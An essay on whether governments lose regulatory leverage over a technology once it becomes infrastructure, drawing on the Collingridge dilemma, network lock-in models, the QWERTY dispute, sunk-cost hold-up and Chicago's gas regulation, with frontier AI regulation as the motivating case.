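# Does regulatory leverage over a technology decline once it becomes infrastructure?

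## What is regulatory leverage, and when does a technology count as infrastructure?

Regulatory leverage is how much a government can change a technology, or the firms behind it, for a given cost and delay. Scholars, campaigners and legislators often claim that this leverage shrinks as a technology spreads. Once many people depend on a railway or a telephone network, they argue, the government can no longer do much about it, so it has to regulate early. Regulation is early if a government adopts binding rules before users depend on the technology, and late if it adopts them afterwards. The claim matters for artificial intelligence because governments are now deciding how soon to bind the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Governments that believe they are about to lose their chance to regulate have a strong reason to hurry.

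That belief is common in recent writing on AI. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, urges governments to act soon because several developments could leave them unable to restrain AI later, even if they all agreed that they should. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) gives infrastructural lock-in as one reason why the timing of a rule matters as much as its content. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, points out that privacy laws came long after social media companies had settled their business models, and that some countries have passed none. These are versions of the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that change is easy while nobody can foresee the need for it, but slow and expensive once the need is clear (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025).

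People who argue this way tend to conflate claims about lock-in, regulatory capture and regulatory leverage. Lock-in means that users stay with a technology because switching alone would leave them worse off. Regulatory capture means that regulation comes to serve the regulated firms at the public's expense. The claim about leverage is separate, because a government can keep its leverage in both cases. Households can be stuck with a water company whose prices the government sets every year, and a captured agency may keep all its power but use it to serve the firms it regulates. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, as they already do against current attempts at regulation, but lobbying isn't capture if it fails to change what regulators do.

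### Dependence and substitutes

Star and Ruhleder (1996), in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, argued that infrastructure is a relation between a system and the people who have organised their work around it, so the useful question is when something is infrastructure, and for whom. A cook uses the water supply to make dinner, a plumber works on it directly, and a city planner treats it as one variable among many. Star and Ruhleder listed eight features of infrastructure, including that people stop noticing it until it breaks and that it inherits the strengths and limits of whatever was there before, which is why optical fibres run along old railway lines. On this view, size does not make a technology infrastructure, and a technology can become infrastructure, or cease to be it, without any change to its components.

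In *An Economic Theory of Infrastructure and Commons Management*, the legal scholar Brett Frischmann (2005) uses economics to define infrastructure as a resource that meets three conditions. One person can use it without getting in another's way, at least until it becomes congested. People want it mainly as an input to other things they make or do. Those things vary widely and include some that nobody sells. Drivers may enjoy driving itself, but most of the value of a road system comes from the trade, work and visits it makes possible. Much of that value is not reflected in prices, so a regulator who wants to change the network will struggle to find out what the change would disrupt.

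In *Commons and Growth*, a review of Frischmann's later book on the subject, Benkler (2013) rightly called the definition extremely expansive, since it includes lakes, basic research and ideas. That breadth suited Frischmann, who wanted to argue for open access to such things. It is less useful for a question about regulators, because an idea has no firm running it and isn't something a government can lose control over. The three conditions also leave out whether users could switch to something else.

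For the purposes of regulation, infrastructure has to be defined as a shared system that many other activities both depend on and cannot quickly replace. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, draws on Star and Ruhleder for much the same test for AI. AI becomes infrastructural when others organise their practices around it, they need access to it to take part, and replacing it would cause serious disruption.

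European financial supervisors have had to find a way to measure this. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, they designate certain technology suppliers to banks, insurers and markets as critical. *DORA EU Regulators Announce List of Critical ICT Third Party Providers*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis (2025), gives the four criteria: the damage if the supplier failed on a large scale, the importance of the financial firms that rely on it, how concentrated that reliance is, and how easily those firms could replace its services. For substitutability, the legal text in Advisera's *CDR 2024-1502 Article 5* requires supervisors to calculate the share of financial firms for which no other supplier has the capacity to provide the same service.

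This yields a number that can rise or fall from year to year, which a claim about timing requires. It also reveals an ambiguity, because a bank may depend completely on cloud computing but only mildly on any one cloud company. A government in that position may no longer be able to do without the technology but still have plenty of leverage over each firm that sells it.

### Monopolies, carriers and networks

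A natural monopoly is a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than two or more could. Water mains are the standard example, because a second set of pipes down the same street would double the digging without serving anyone new. Competition won't hold prices down in such a market, so governments often regulate the supplier or own it.

A common carrier is a firm that must by law serve everyone on reasonable and equal terms. Frischmann, citing the communications researcher Mark Cooper, notes that canals, railways, the telegraph and the telephone all operated as common carriers, mostly under private ownership. People still pay for equal access, through tolls and stamps for example, and governments can still restrict what travels over the network, as they do with hazardous cargo.

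Network effects arise when a service becomes more valuable to each user as others join, as the telephone did. Some systems combine network effects with natural monopoly, but a social media platform can have strong network effects without a physical network, such as pipes, that a rival would have to duplicate. Frischmann complains that analysts too often apply one of these labels to a system, assume that the government should intervene as little as possible, and never ask what people use the system for.

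### What leverage consists of

Leverage has four components: legal authority, knowledge, political support and the cost of compliance. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, similarly distinguishes knowing enough about a risk from having the capacity to act on it.

Legal authority means powers that will stand up in court, and the United States has been improvising its authority over AI. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make the AI company Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The government halted a leading firm's newest product without a statute made for the purpose, but the restriction ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. The paper uses the term "regulatory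 debt" for what builds up when a government stretches laws written for other purposes over new industries.

Ramzanali and Lenhart also discuss a proposal to model an AI regulator on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. They argue that this body works only because nearly a century of securities law backs it and a government agency supervises it. Such authority takes decades to build, so an old industry's regulator may well have stronger powers than a young one's.

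Knowledge covers what a technology does, whom it harms and what a remedy would achieve. It usually grows with experience, but outsiders can also lose access to information about an industry. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team in 2017, says social media companies began sharing data with outside researchers around then but later reversed that decision. Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers in 2021, Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle in 2024. The companies had granted access voluntarily, so they could withdraw it. In the EU, the Digital Services Act now gives researchers a legal route to the data.

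Political support is whatever keeps legislators and officials behind a rule when firms and their customers object. The cost of compliance is what those firms and customers must spend or give up to obey, and it depends heavily on how officials design the rule. Barnett describes an international regime that would forbid training AI models above a set amount of computation but let people keep using existing models. If states could not trust the monitoring, they might have to pursue the same goal by switching the chips off altogether, which would cost far more because they would also lose the economic benefits of existing AI.

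These components can move in different directions or start from very different levels. Engineers could not calculate the odds of a severe accident at a nuclear plant with much confidence. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, control was strong anyway because there were few plants, competent organisations ran them, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety in principle.

### Leverage over what?

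The phrase "leverage over a technology" is too vague, because a government may want to change any of five things: the prices that firms charge, their conduct towards customers and rivals, the safety of the product, the structure of the industry (how many firms there are, and which parts of the business each may own), or whether anyone uses the technology at all. A cap on water bills changes prices, a common-carrier duty changes conduct, and a forced break-up changes structure but may not affect safety.

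Cars show why the distinction matters. In 1900 a city could have banned private cars from its streets with little disruption, because hardly anyone had one. By the 1960s Americans had chosen their homes and jobs on the assumption that they would drive, so a ban was no longer feasible.

Regulatory leverage over exhaust fumes, by contrast, grew as cars became common. Nobody in 1900 knew that car exhaust could produce smog in sunlight; the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit worked that out in Los Angeles in the 1950s. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a general pattern in which advocates of pollution controls lose the first round or two, then start to win as growing traffic strengthens the case for control and engineers find cheaper ways to provide it. The clean-up came after millions of dirty cars were already on the road, and people breathed the fumes in the meantime. The article counts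 this sequence as a success only where the environment can recover from the delay.

### What would count as a loss

Regulatory leverage has fallen if the same change costs more, takes longer or achieves less than it would have earlier. A fair comparison measures cost relative to what the rule achieves, so a higher total cost alone is weak evidence that leverage has fallen. For example, fitting filters to ten million cars costs more than fitting them to ten thousand, but it also cleans up far more exhaust, and each filter may be cheaper.

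The absence of a law also doesn't show that leverage has been lost. Belli notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, but it had none when the platforms were small either, so Congress may never have had the will to pass one. Europe did pass a strong privacy law, yet Belli finds the trade in personal data "still going strong." That would be evidence of lost leverage if the same law would have achieved more ten years earlier. It might have, but Belli doesn't make that comparison.

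Control that has become difficult is also very different from control that has become impossible. Barnett lists fifteen ways governments might lose the option of restraining AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse. The five rated almost impossible to reverse all concern either advances in technique or dangerous models that somebody has already built or released. Societal dependence on AI is rated only "difficult", and company influence is rated reversible. These ratings are one researcher's judgements, not measurements, but they fit the idea that dependence mostly makes control harder, which is a weaker claim than the slogan about regulating early or never.

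### Why the record is hard to read

Nobody can rerun the history of the railways with earlier rules, so any claim that a late rule would have worked better earlier can't be tested directly. Recombinant DNA experiments, which splice genetic material from different organisms, present a similar problem. In the early 1970s some biologists feared that these experiments might let something catastrophic loose. Research paused, then resumed under tighter laboratory rules, and no catastrophe followed. *Social Control of Technological Risks* allows that the experts may have managed a real risk well, or may have taken a gamble and been lucky, since the visible outcome would be the same. The nearest substitutes for a direct test are comparisons between countries that regulated the same technology at different dates, or between two attempts at the same reform in one country. Countries differ in much besides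 timing, so these comparisons never fully isolate its effect.

Governments also tend to regulate early when a technology frighten people, and the fear lasts. Dread of nuclear power accounts for a good part of both the early rules on reactors and their tight control, so a comparison with social media might give too much credit to the early rules. Dread is also a poor guide to harm. *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts the toll of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster at roughly 35 deaths soon afterwards and about 4,000 projected deaths from cancer. It estimates that American coal-fired power caused 23,600 deaths in 2004 alone and 13,200 in 2010, and attributes the fall to tighter controls. Coal plants had been supplying the grid for generations by then, so late rules can achieve a great deal.

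Researchers rarely study technologies that failed, but Star and Ruhleder studied one, the Worm Community System. It was software for about 1,400 biologists who worked on a nematode, and its features included a genetic map, a directory of scientists and a newsletter. Over about three years, the research team visited 25 laboratories and interviewed more than 100 biologists. Most of them liked the system, but most never signed on. Others turned to Gopher and Mosaic, early tools for finding things on the internet. An official who drafted careful rules for the Worm Community System in 1992 would have wasted the effort and could have waited without losing anything.

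Histories of regulation focus on railways, power grids and telephones because those technologies succeeded. This selection makes early regulation look better than it was, because it leaves out technologies that failed before anyone needed a rule, as well as those that an early rule stopped, whose lost benefits nobody can now measure.

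## Why would control become harder as a technology spreads?

The Collingridge dilemma is named after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy who set it out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Most people who cite the book quote the same sentence, and many shorten it. The version in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) calls control difficult, and late control "costly and slow". *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* includes the words "and not rarely impossible" after "difficult". So Collingridge thought control could fail altogether, but he described late control in terms of money and time. Popular versions are more dramatic. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) compares late control to putting a genie back in its bottle, which implies that it is impossible rather than expensive.

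Collingridge didn't expect better forecasting to make up for the lack of early knowledge, because a technology's development depends on too many unknowns. His 1979 thesis, *The fallibilist theory of value and its application to decision making*, had already argued that any decision may prove wrong, so decisions that are easy to reverse are worth more. That is why so much of the 1980 book is about what it takes to correct a mistake.

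Early ignorance about a technology's harms is less common than the dilemma implies. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a new technology need not bring a new kind of harm. A new engine still burns fuel, so chemists can predict much of what its exhaust will contain, and officials already know how to write limits for it. Officials have more trouble when scientists discover a new way for something familiar to do harm. Chlorofluorocarbons, the gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators, were already widely used when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out in the 1970s that they could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. According to the article, such discoveries are likely to cause more delay and conflict than new technologies do.

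The dilemma is also vague about time. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, identify assumptions in the dilemma about timing, knowledge and who has the power to act. They note that Collingridge never said exactly what he meant by "early" and "late". He also took it for granted that scientific research is much easier to control than a market. Without dates, a government can't use the dilemma to work out how long it has to act, only as a guide to what to look at while a technology spreads.

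### The cost of correcting a mistake

Collingridge called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its control cost. A bus company that regrets buying diesel buses has a low control cost because it can sell them and buy others, but a city that has dug an underground line in the wrong place can't move the tunnel. Genus and Stirling also recover a distinction between corrigibility, which is how easily people can fix a particular mistake, and controllability, which is how effectively, cheaply and quickly society can redirect a technology as a whole. Controllability is close to regulatory leverage, but Collingridge wanted anyone outside the incumbent firms to have it, not only governments.

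A technology costs more to control as equipment, habits and interests build up around it, a process called entrenchment. Much of this happens because other technologies adapt to it, as car engines and oil refineries did to leaded petrol. Liebert and Schmidt describe a web of dependencies that keeps a technology on its existing path. Changing one part then means paying to change everything that engineers designed around it.

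Wide use alone does not entrench a technology, though. The European Union phased out ordinary incandescent light bulbs between 2009 and 2012, although homes across the continent used them. People already had to replace these bulbs every year or two, and the new ones fitted the same sockets, so nobody had to change the wiring.

Collingridge thought scale mattered a great deal. He studied prefabricated high-rise housing, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle. He treated large units, long lead times, high capital costs and a need for specialised infrastructure as warning signs. But engineers have good reasons to build big. Hirsh and Sovacool explain in *Technological Systems and Momentum Change* that a steam pipe with three times the circumference carries nine times the volume. American electricity companies therefore moved from a 5-megawatt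 turbine in 1905 to 1,300-megawatt units in 1972.

Those savings depend on the original decision being right. Suppose a company expects to need another 1,000 megawatts in ten years. It can start one large plant now, or build a 100-megawatt plant every year. If demand stops growing in the fourth year, a company building small plants can stop with three or four finished, while a company building the large one has an unfinished plant that produces nothing.

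Planners often chose the large plant anyway, and Collingridge explained this with the "hedging circle". Planners feared a shortage more than a surplus, so they made generous forecasts of demand and built enough power stations to meet them. Households and factories adjusted to the plentiful supply and used more. Demand therefore rose to roughly the forecast level, and planners made the next forecast in the same way. Energy efficiency and small local generators looked risky because planners judged every option by its risk of causing a shortage.

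American figures are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Hirsh and Sovacool report that electricity use grew by about 7% a year from 1920 to 1973, a rate that doubles demand every decade. But the price also fell, from 544 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1892 to 10 cents in 1970 (at 2004 prices), and cheap power would have raised demand even if every forecast had been modest. After fuel prices jumped in 1973, growth averaged about 2.4% a year over the next three decades. Forecasters also repeatedly cut their estimates of nuclear capacity in the year 2000 over some twenty years. It seems the circle of high forecasts and rising demand could continue only while electricity got cheaper.

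Competition, which for Collingridge included rivalry between countries as well as firms, narrows the options further. Once everybody assumes that one design will prevail, competitors race to improve it and neglect the alternatives. A regulator who later wants a substitute may find that nobody has developed one.

Experts can also make control harder. Collingridge complained that governments and large organisations commission most technical advice, and that the experts they hire tend to be too optimistic about the technologies their clients favour. Secrecy protects weak claims from criticism, and sometimes a whole field relies on one person. In the 1930s Robert Kehoe was the leading authority on lead in the environment, and his findings determined a threshold for safe exposure that turned out to be wrong. *Social Control of Technological Risks* recounts a similar argument by Ludwig, Hilborn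 and Walters that because nobody knows exactly how many fish a fleet can safely take, political pressure leads to larger catches.

If incumbents pay for most of the research on a technology, a government that waits for better evidence may find that the evidence is still poor and the technology has become harder to control. This complicates the usual reading of the Collingridge dilemma, in which knowledge improves as control weakens.

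Genus and Stirling found that writers on "responsible innovation", a movement to bring public concerns into research, often cite the dilemma but tend to ignore competition, dogmatism and scale. That omission is serious for anyone interested in timing, because these problems don't automatically get worse each year. Governments can address them at almost any date, even after missing the early stage, by funding rival experts, opening up files or favouring smaller units.

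### Momentum and first choices

The historian Thomas Hughes reached a related view in his 1983 book *Networks of Power*, which compared the early electric power systems of several cities. As *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* summarises it, Chicago and Berlin each had a few large power stations while London had a great many small ones, although engineers in all three cities could draw on the same science. Hughes attributed the difference largely to local politics, including the way London divided authority among its districts.

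Once such a system matures, it acquires what Hughes called technological momentum, a tendency to keep growing in the same direction. The system includes companies, government agencies, professional societies and universities as well as machines. American universities, for example, set up electrical engineering degrees to train the utilities' future managers. Those managers preferred "conservative" inventions, which improve the system they already run, to "radical" ones that might replace it. They also tried to take control of anything outside the system that might change it.

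Hughes wrote that a mature technological system can still change direction through "a confluence of contingency, catastrophe and conversion", meaning unforeseen events, disasters and changes of mind. Public discussion of AI often leaves out this possibility. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) argues that nearly every influential American who speaks about AI presents it as fundamentally out of control, while most academic specialists hold that society shapes technology.

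Hirsh and Sovacool use the American electricity industry to show how a mature system can change direction. In the 1960s almost everyone with a stake in the industry was content with it. Then the engineering stopped improving. The most efficient plants were unreliable, and units above 1,000 megawatts had distorted turbine blades and furnace problems. The 1973 energy crisis pushed up costs, and customers who were used to falling prices turned against the companies. In 1978 Congress passed the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act. An obscure part of the act encouraged small plants that generate electricity and use the leftover heat in industry, and another provision spurred research on wind and solar power. By 1995 solar electricity cost about 70% less than in 1980, and the utilities were no longer the only producers.

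This is good evidence that a system can change direction after most of a century, but weaker evidence of regulatory leverage. Congress didn't foresee the effects of its law, and it acted after bad engineering and high prices had weakened the industry. The same law might have achieved very little in 1955. A government can, on Hughes's account, take advantage of such weakness, but it can't count on an industry being weak when it wants to regulate.

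The political theorist Langdon Winner wrote in 1980 that people have by far the most freedom when they first introduce a technology. He said that equipment, investment and habit then fix their choices, and "the original flexibility vanishes for all practical purposes" (quoted in Leach, 2026, *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*).

Winner overstates how hard it is to change an established technology, and some of his own examples count against him. Designers of buses, buildings and pavements had neglected disabled people for generations. After disabled Americans organised in the 1970s, engineers began to redesign them, even though the public had long depended on the existing designs. The makers of a mechanical tomato harvester that eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs in California added electronic sorters after they had settled the basic design. Winner thought this addition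 changed the balance of wealth and power in the state's farming.

Early flexibility also benefits whoever makes the choices. Leach studied six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024 because Winner's passage suggested that early debates matter most. The 21 people who testified came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Acting early gives the public little extra influence if companies dominate the early debates.

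### The arithmetic of lock-in

The economist Brian Arthur gave a more exact account in a 1989 article, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. The "increasing returns" of the title include network effects. A simple version of Arthur's model has two networks, Red and Blue. Newcomers arrive one at a time, in random order, and half prefer Red and half prefer Blue. A newcomer values the preferred network at 10 and the other at 6, plus 1 for each person who has already joined that network.

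At first everybody joins the network they prefer, and the lead drifts back and forth as if decided by coin tosses. Suppose Red reaches 15 members when Blue has 10. A newcomer who prefers Blue would get 10 + 10 = 20 from Blue but 6 + 15 = 21 from Red, and so joins Red. Red's lead grows to 6, the next person who prefers Blue has even more reason to join Red, and from then on everybody does. This happens as soon as either network leads by more than 4. Which network gets that lead first is a matter of chance, and it takes 25 arrivals on average if newcomers who are exactly indifferent follow their own taste.

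A government can keep Blue in use by paying people to join it. If Red leads by *n* members, a newcomer who prefers Blue gives up 6 + *n* − 10 by choosing it, so the government has to pay them *n* − 4. Each recruit reduces the lead by one, so the next payment is smaller by one. Bringing the lead back to 4 costs (*n* − 4)(*n* − 3)/2 in total.

| Red's lead | Payment to the next newcomer who prefers Blue | Total payments to bring the lead back to 4 |
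|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 | 21 |
| 50 | 46 | 1,081 |
| 100 | 96 | 4,656 |

Undoing a lead ten times as large costs more than 200 times as much. Even these totals are low, because they assume that every new arrival prefers Blue. Someone who prefers Red would want *n* + 4.

This is about the strongest case for early action, but Collingridge's problem still applies. When Red leads by one or two members, a small payment could decide the outcome, but nobody knows whether Blue is worth saving. The economic historian Paul David called governments in this position "blind giants" because they have the most power over a network when they know the least about it.

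The bill grows so fast because the government is paying people to join a small network one by one. If everyone moved at once, nobody would need compensation for that. Suppose that 1,000 people use Red and nobody uses Blue, but engineers have improved Blue so much that it is now worth 10 to each person, compared with 6 for Red, before counting other users. Each other user of the same network adds 1. While everyone is on Red, each person gets 6 + 999 = 1,005, and a person who leaves alone gets 10. If all of them leave on the same day, each gets 10 + 999 = 1,009. The move is then worthwhile as long as new equipment and retraining cost less than 4 per person.

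A government that can set one date for everyone to switch removes the obstacle that keeps users locked in. Sweden did this on 3 September 1967, when the whole country switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. No subsidy would have persuaded a sensible driver to switch alone. Railways have changed track gauge in a similar way. The Swedish authorities still had to alter junctions, signs and buses, and about 83% of voters had rejected the idea in a 1955 referendum.

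The model also doesn't imply that users are on the wrong network. If tastes remain evenly divided, 1,000 people on Red get an average of 8 + 999 = 1,007 each. Splitting them into two networks of 500, so that everyone had their favourite, would give them only 10 + 499 = 509 each, and moving them all to Blue would not change the average. Arthur did find bad outcomes in versions of the model where one technology improves faster than the other as people adopt it, because early luck can then favour the one with less potential. Whether this happens often in real markets is an empirical question, which economists have debated using the example of the typewriter keyboard.

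### The QWERTY dispute

David's 1985 article *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* made the standard keyboard the most famous case of lock-in. Christopher Latham Sholes and his partners worked out the layout around 1870 for a machine whose typebars tended to jam, and Remington began selling it a few years later. Better machines soon reduced jamming, but by then typists were learning to touch-type on QWERTY. Offices therefore bought QWERTY machines, which gave new typists a reason to learn it. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936. David cited wartime US Navy experiments in which the speed gained from Dvorak's layout repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days. Hardly anyone adopted it, and David concluded that the industry had standardised too early on the wrong system.

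The story became a stock example, and *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* mentions it in passing as a case of momentum. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis reexamined the evidence and found it weak. The Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak's layout and given 18 others further practice on QWERTY, but it calculated the two groups' starting speeds differently, which favored Dvorak's layout. Dvorak, who stood to gain from a good result, was serving in the Navy as an efficiency expert and appears to have been involved in the tests.

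A 1956 study for the US government's General Services Administration had the opposite result. Earle Strong retrained ten QWERTY typists on Dvorak's layout, and they needed more than 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. With further practice, they improved less than a group that had stayed with QWERTY. Dvorak's supporters have accused Strong of bias, so both trials are open to doubt. Liebowitz and Margolis also reviewed later ergonomic research, which found at most a modest advantage for Dvorak's layout.

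They also had a simpler objection. If retraining paid for itself in ten days, any large employer could have retrained its own typists and kept the profit, without waiting for the rest of the world to switch. Firms that spend heavily on typing had every reason to notice this, so their failure to retrain suggests that it was never that profitable. I think this objection to David's account is the hardest to answer.

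Switching costs are still real. Strong's typists lost weeks of work, and a rule requiring every office to change keyboards would have imposed that loss on millions of people. But showing that a market has settled on an inferior standard takes evidence that a specific alternative is better and that its benefits exceed the cost of switching. The existing standard's age or popularity doesn't show this.

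In a 1995 article, Liebowitz and Margolis separated choices that people regret only in hindsight from avoidable ones, where people knew of a better option at the time and could have chosen it. An early rule would clearly have helped only in the avoidable cases. Many of the mistakes that worried Collingridge could be recognized only in hindsight, because an early regulator would have known no more about the harm than anyone else.

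The keyboard dispute is about whether users would have been better off with a different product, but regulators often act for people who don't use the product, such as the neighbours of a smoky factory. A technology can suit everyone who buys it and still harm others enough to justify changing it. Switching costs then make a late rule more expensive, even though the market never locked customers into an inferior product.

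## Why might governments gain leverage once a network is built?

When users can't easily leave a network, the company that built it can't easily leave either. Much of a water or gas company's spending is sunk, meaning it goes into assets that nobody can move or resell for another use. A pipe under a street, for example, is worth very little except to whoever supplies that street.

Suppose a company is deciding whether to build a waterworks. Running it would cost $4 million a year, and repaying investors with a normal profit would take another $10 million, so the company will build only if it expects at least $14 million a year in revenue. Once the waterworks is built, closing it would not recover the investors' money, so the company is better off staying open as long as its revenue exceeds $4 million a year. A regulator can then cut the company's revenue by up to $10 million a year without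 causing it to close.

Borrowing doesn't protect the company. If revenue falls to $5 million, the company can't repay its lenders and goes bankrupt. But Spiller and Tommasi (2004) point out in *The Institutions of Regulation* that lenders who take over such a plant face the same choice, so they keep it running too.

The regulator can also use that $10 million to change how the company operates. If prices stay fixed, a purification rule that costs $3 million a year would have stopped the company from building, but once the company has built, it will obey the rule. A rule that costs $12 million a year would close the works. Sunk investment therefore gives a government leverage over prices and over moderate changes in safety or conduct, but much less over changes that amount to building a new network.

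Hold-up means using the other side's sunk investment or dependence to extract better terms after the fact. *Transaction Cost Regulation* (Spiller, 2011) gives an example from San Francisco. In 1882 the city agreed to pay its private water company $2.50 a month for each fire hydrant, and in 1895 it raised this to $5.00 in return for larger pipes and a longer network. From 1898, after the company had made these investments and could not practically undo them, the city cut the payment in steps to $1.75, which the company called a breach of trust.

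Utilities combine sunk investment with few suppliers and a product that nearly every voter buys, so politicians have a strong motive to lower utility prices. Sunk costs alone don't attract this pressure. Steel mills are as hard to convert to other uses as waterworks, but few voters know the price of steel.

### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon described a similar shift of power in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book on multinational companies. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains how it works. A mining company that can choose between several countries gets generous terms from the one it picks. Once the company has dug the mine, it can't move it, and local people gradually learn how to run one. If the mine does better than anyone expected, the original terms also look far too generous. The government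 then raises taxes or seizes the mine, which makes the original bargain obsolete.

Many governments nationalised foreign mines and oilfields in the early 1970s, as Vernon's theory would predict. The theory did much worse when researchers tested it on manufacturing, where investments are smaller and easier to move, and where governments often want the company's next product as well as its current one. Even mining companies could protect themselves if they had allies. When Chile nationalised its copper industry in 1971, it took over the mines of two American companies. Kennecott, which had allies in Chile and abroad, recovered nearly the full value of its investment, while Anaconda, which had no Chilean allies, got nothing.

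In 1968, Harold Demsetz suggested that a city could avoid regulating a monopoly by auctioning the franchise to the company that offered the best terms. The economist Oliver Williamson replied in a 1976 article on cable television that no contract can anticipate decades of changes in technology and demand. Companies can also gain leverage over governments, because the winner of the auction can demand better terms once its equipment and experience make it hard to replace. The city will need an agency to monitor the company anyway. Moszoro and Spiller (2016), in *Coase and the Transaction Cost Approach to Regulation*, conclude from this that a long franchise contract differs from regulation only in degree.

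*The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (Levy and Spiller, 1994) compares how far political institutions in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom allowed governments to expropriate privatised telephone companies through ordinary administrative decisions. Spiller and Tommasi conclude from it that clever pricing rules do little good until something, such as independent courts, restrains the government that applies them.

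### Gas in Chicago

Chicago's gas companies began selling gas around 1850. In *The Institutional Antecedents of State Utility Regulation*, Troesken (1994) reports that distribution, mostly through underground mains, made up about 40% of their costs. The companies couldn't move those mains to another city if Chicago's politicians turned against them. But the city couldn't set gas prices without permission from the state legislature, which protected the companies for half a century.

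The city controlled who could dig up the streets and used that control to bargain. In 1891 it promised one company protection from competition in exchange for gradual price cuts, but within four years it had let in two rivals.

Competition and a cheaper way of making gas brought the price per thousand cubic feet down from $2.38 in 1878 to $1.00 in 1897. That year the companies persuaded the legislature to pass the Gas Acts, which let them merge and allowed a single property owner to block a new main along a street. No new competitor entered after that, the price stopped falling, and the city started trying to set it.

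| Year | What happened | Price the city ordered | Price customers paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | The city ordered a cut, which federal courts later blocked | $0.75 | $1.00 |
| 1906 | The city and the companies agreed on a price | None | $0.85 |
| 1912 | The city ordered a cut, and the main company fought it in court | $0.70 | $0.80 |
| 1914 | A state commission took over | None | $0.80 |

Chicago's gas price fell in 1906 because the legislature had given the city power over gas prices the year before. The city's voters had approved the new law by 124,545 to 20,504. Even the city's lawyers doubted that it was constitutional, and the Illinois Supreme Court struck it down in 1918. But the threat was enough to make the companies accept a 15% cut, the largest in a single year since 1884.

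In Chicago in 1911, an alderman organised a Seventy Cent Gas League and asked candidates in the city elections to promise gas at that price. The council soon ordered it. The companies now had good reason to want a different regulator, and in 1913 Illinois created a state commission appointed by the governor. The main gas company's lawyer had opposed a state commission, preferring limited local control with a right to go to court. But when the bill came up, the gas companies concentrated on defeating an amendment that would have left Chicago in charge of regulating its own utilities. Charles Merriam, a Chicago alderman, called the final law "the crowning triumph of corporation politics in Illinois."

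Troesken also compared Chicago's prices with those in eight cities where regulation hadn't changed. If the courts had enforced the city's orders, Chicagoans would have paid about 58% of the average price in those cities. Under the state commission, from 1914 to 1924, they paid 68%. This suggests that the companies were right to fear the council, but the 58% figure is based on orders that never took effect. Nobody knows whether the companies would have kept extending and repairing their mains at 70 cents.

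Troesken's *Why Regulate Utilities?* compares the sunk investment to a prison that held consumers and politicians as well as the companies, since Chicagoans couldn't get gas from anyone else without enormous expense. The city had economic leverage over the companies for decades before it had any legal power to use it. When it got that power, the companies asked the legislature and the courts to take it away.

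### When control catches up

Edward Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives a different reason for thinking that late control can work. Knowledge and political support can grow along with the harm, as they did with car exhaust. The paper identifies three types of risk that governments have managed well and three that they have found difficult.

| Record | Type of risk | Examples | Why control was easier or harder |
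|---|---|---|---|
| Managed well | New technology, familiar harm | Exhaust from a new engine | Scientists understand the harm, and officials know how to limit it |
| Managed well | Rare disasters in complex systems | Nuclear power, airlines | Competent operators build in several layers of protection |
| Managed well | Possible catastrophes from research | Gene splicing, particle colliders | Public funders can halt the work, and the researchers know each other |
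| Difficult | Newly discovered kinds of harm | Ozone loss, acid rain | The science is disputed at first, and the technology already has defenders |
| Difficult | Harm that depends on how people use a technology | Smartphones, genetic enhancement | Officials would have to police the behaviour of a great many people |
| Difficult | Loosely defined technologies | AI, nanotechnology | A rule for the whole category covers too much or too little |

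Only the familiar harms clearly support the idea that leverage grows with scale. Newly discovered harms also came under control, but more slowly. Airlines and nuclear plants are weaker evidence because, although their operators learned from experience, strict control didn't depend on growth.

Scientific research is evidence against the idea that governments gain leverage once a network is built. Funders can halt an experiment when only a few scientists can do it, but they lose that leverage as the technique spreads. Parson mentions gene-editing kits, which were already on sale for about $200. A government can withhold a grant from a university laboratory, but it has no such control over thousands of hobbyists working at home.

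Catching up also fails if the harm is sudden or irreversible, as Parson acknowledges. Canada closed its northern cod fishery in 1992, after the stock collapsed. The government had enough leverage to stop a centuries-old industry, but the cod did not return to their former numbers in the following decades.

### What companies and investors can do

Users' dependence also lets a company make threats. Suppose the town pays $14 million a year for water worth $60 million to it. Closing the works would cost the residents $46 million a year and the company only $10 million. But the company would still lose money, so the town has little reason to believe the threat. The threat is more convincing from a company that serves fifty towns, because it may prefer closing one waterworks to having the other 49 towns demand the same price.

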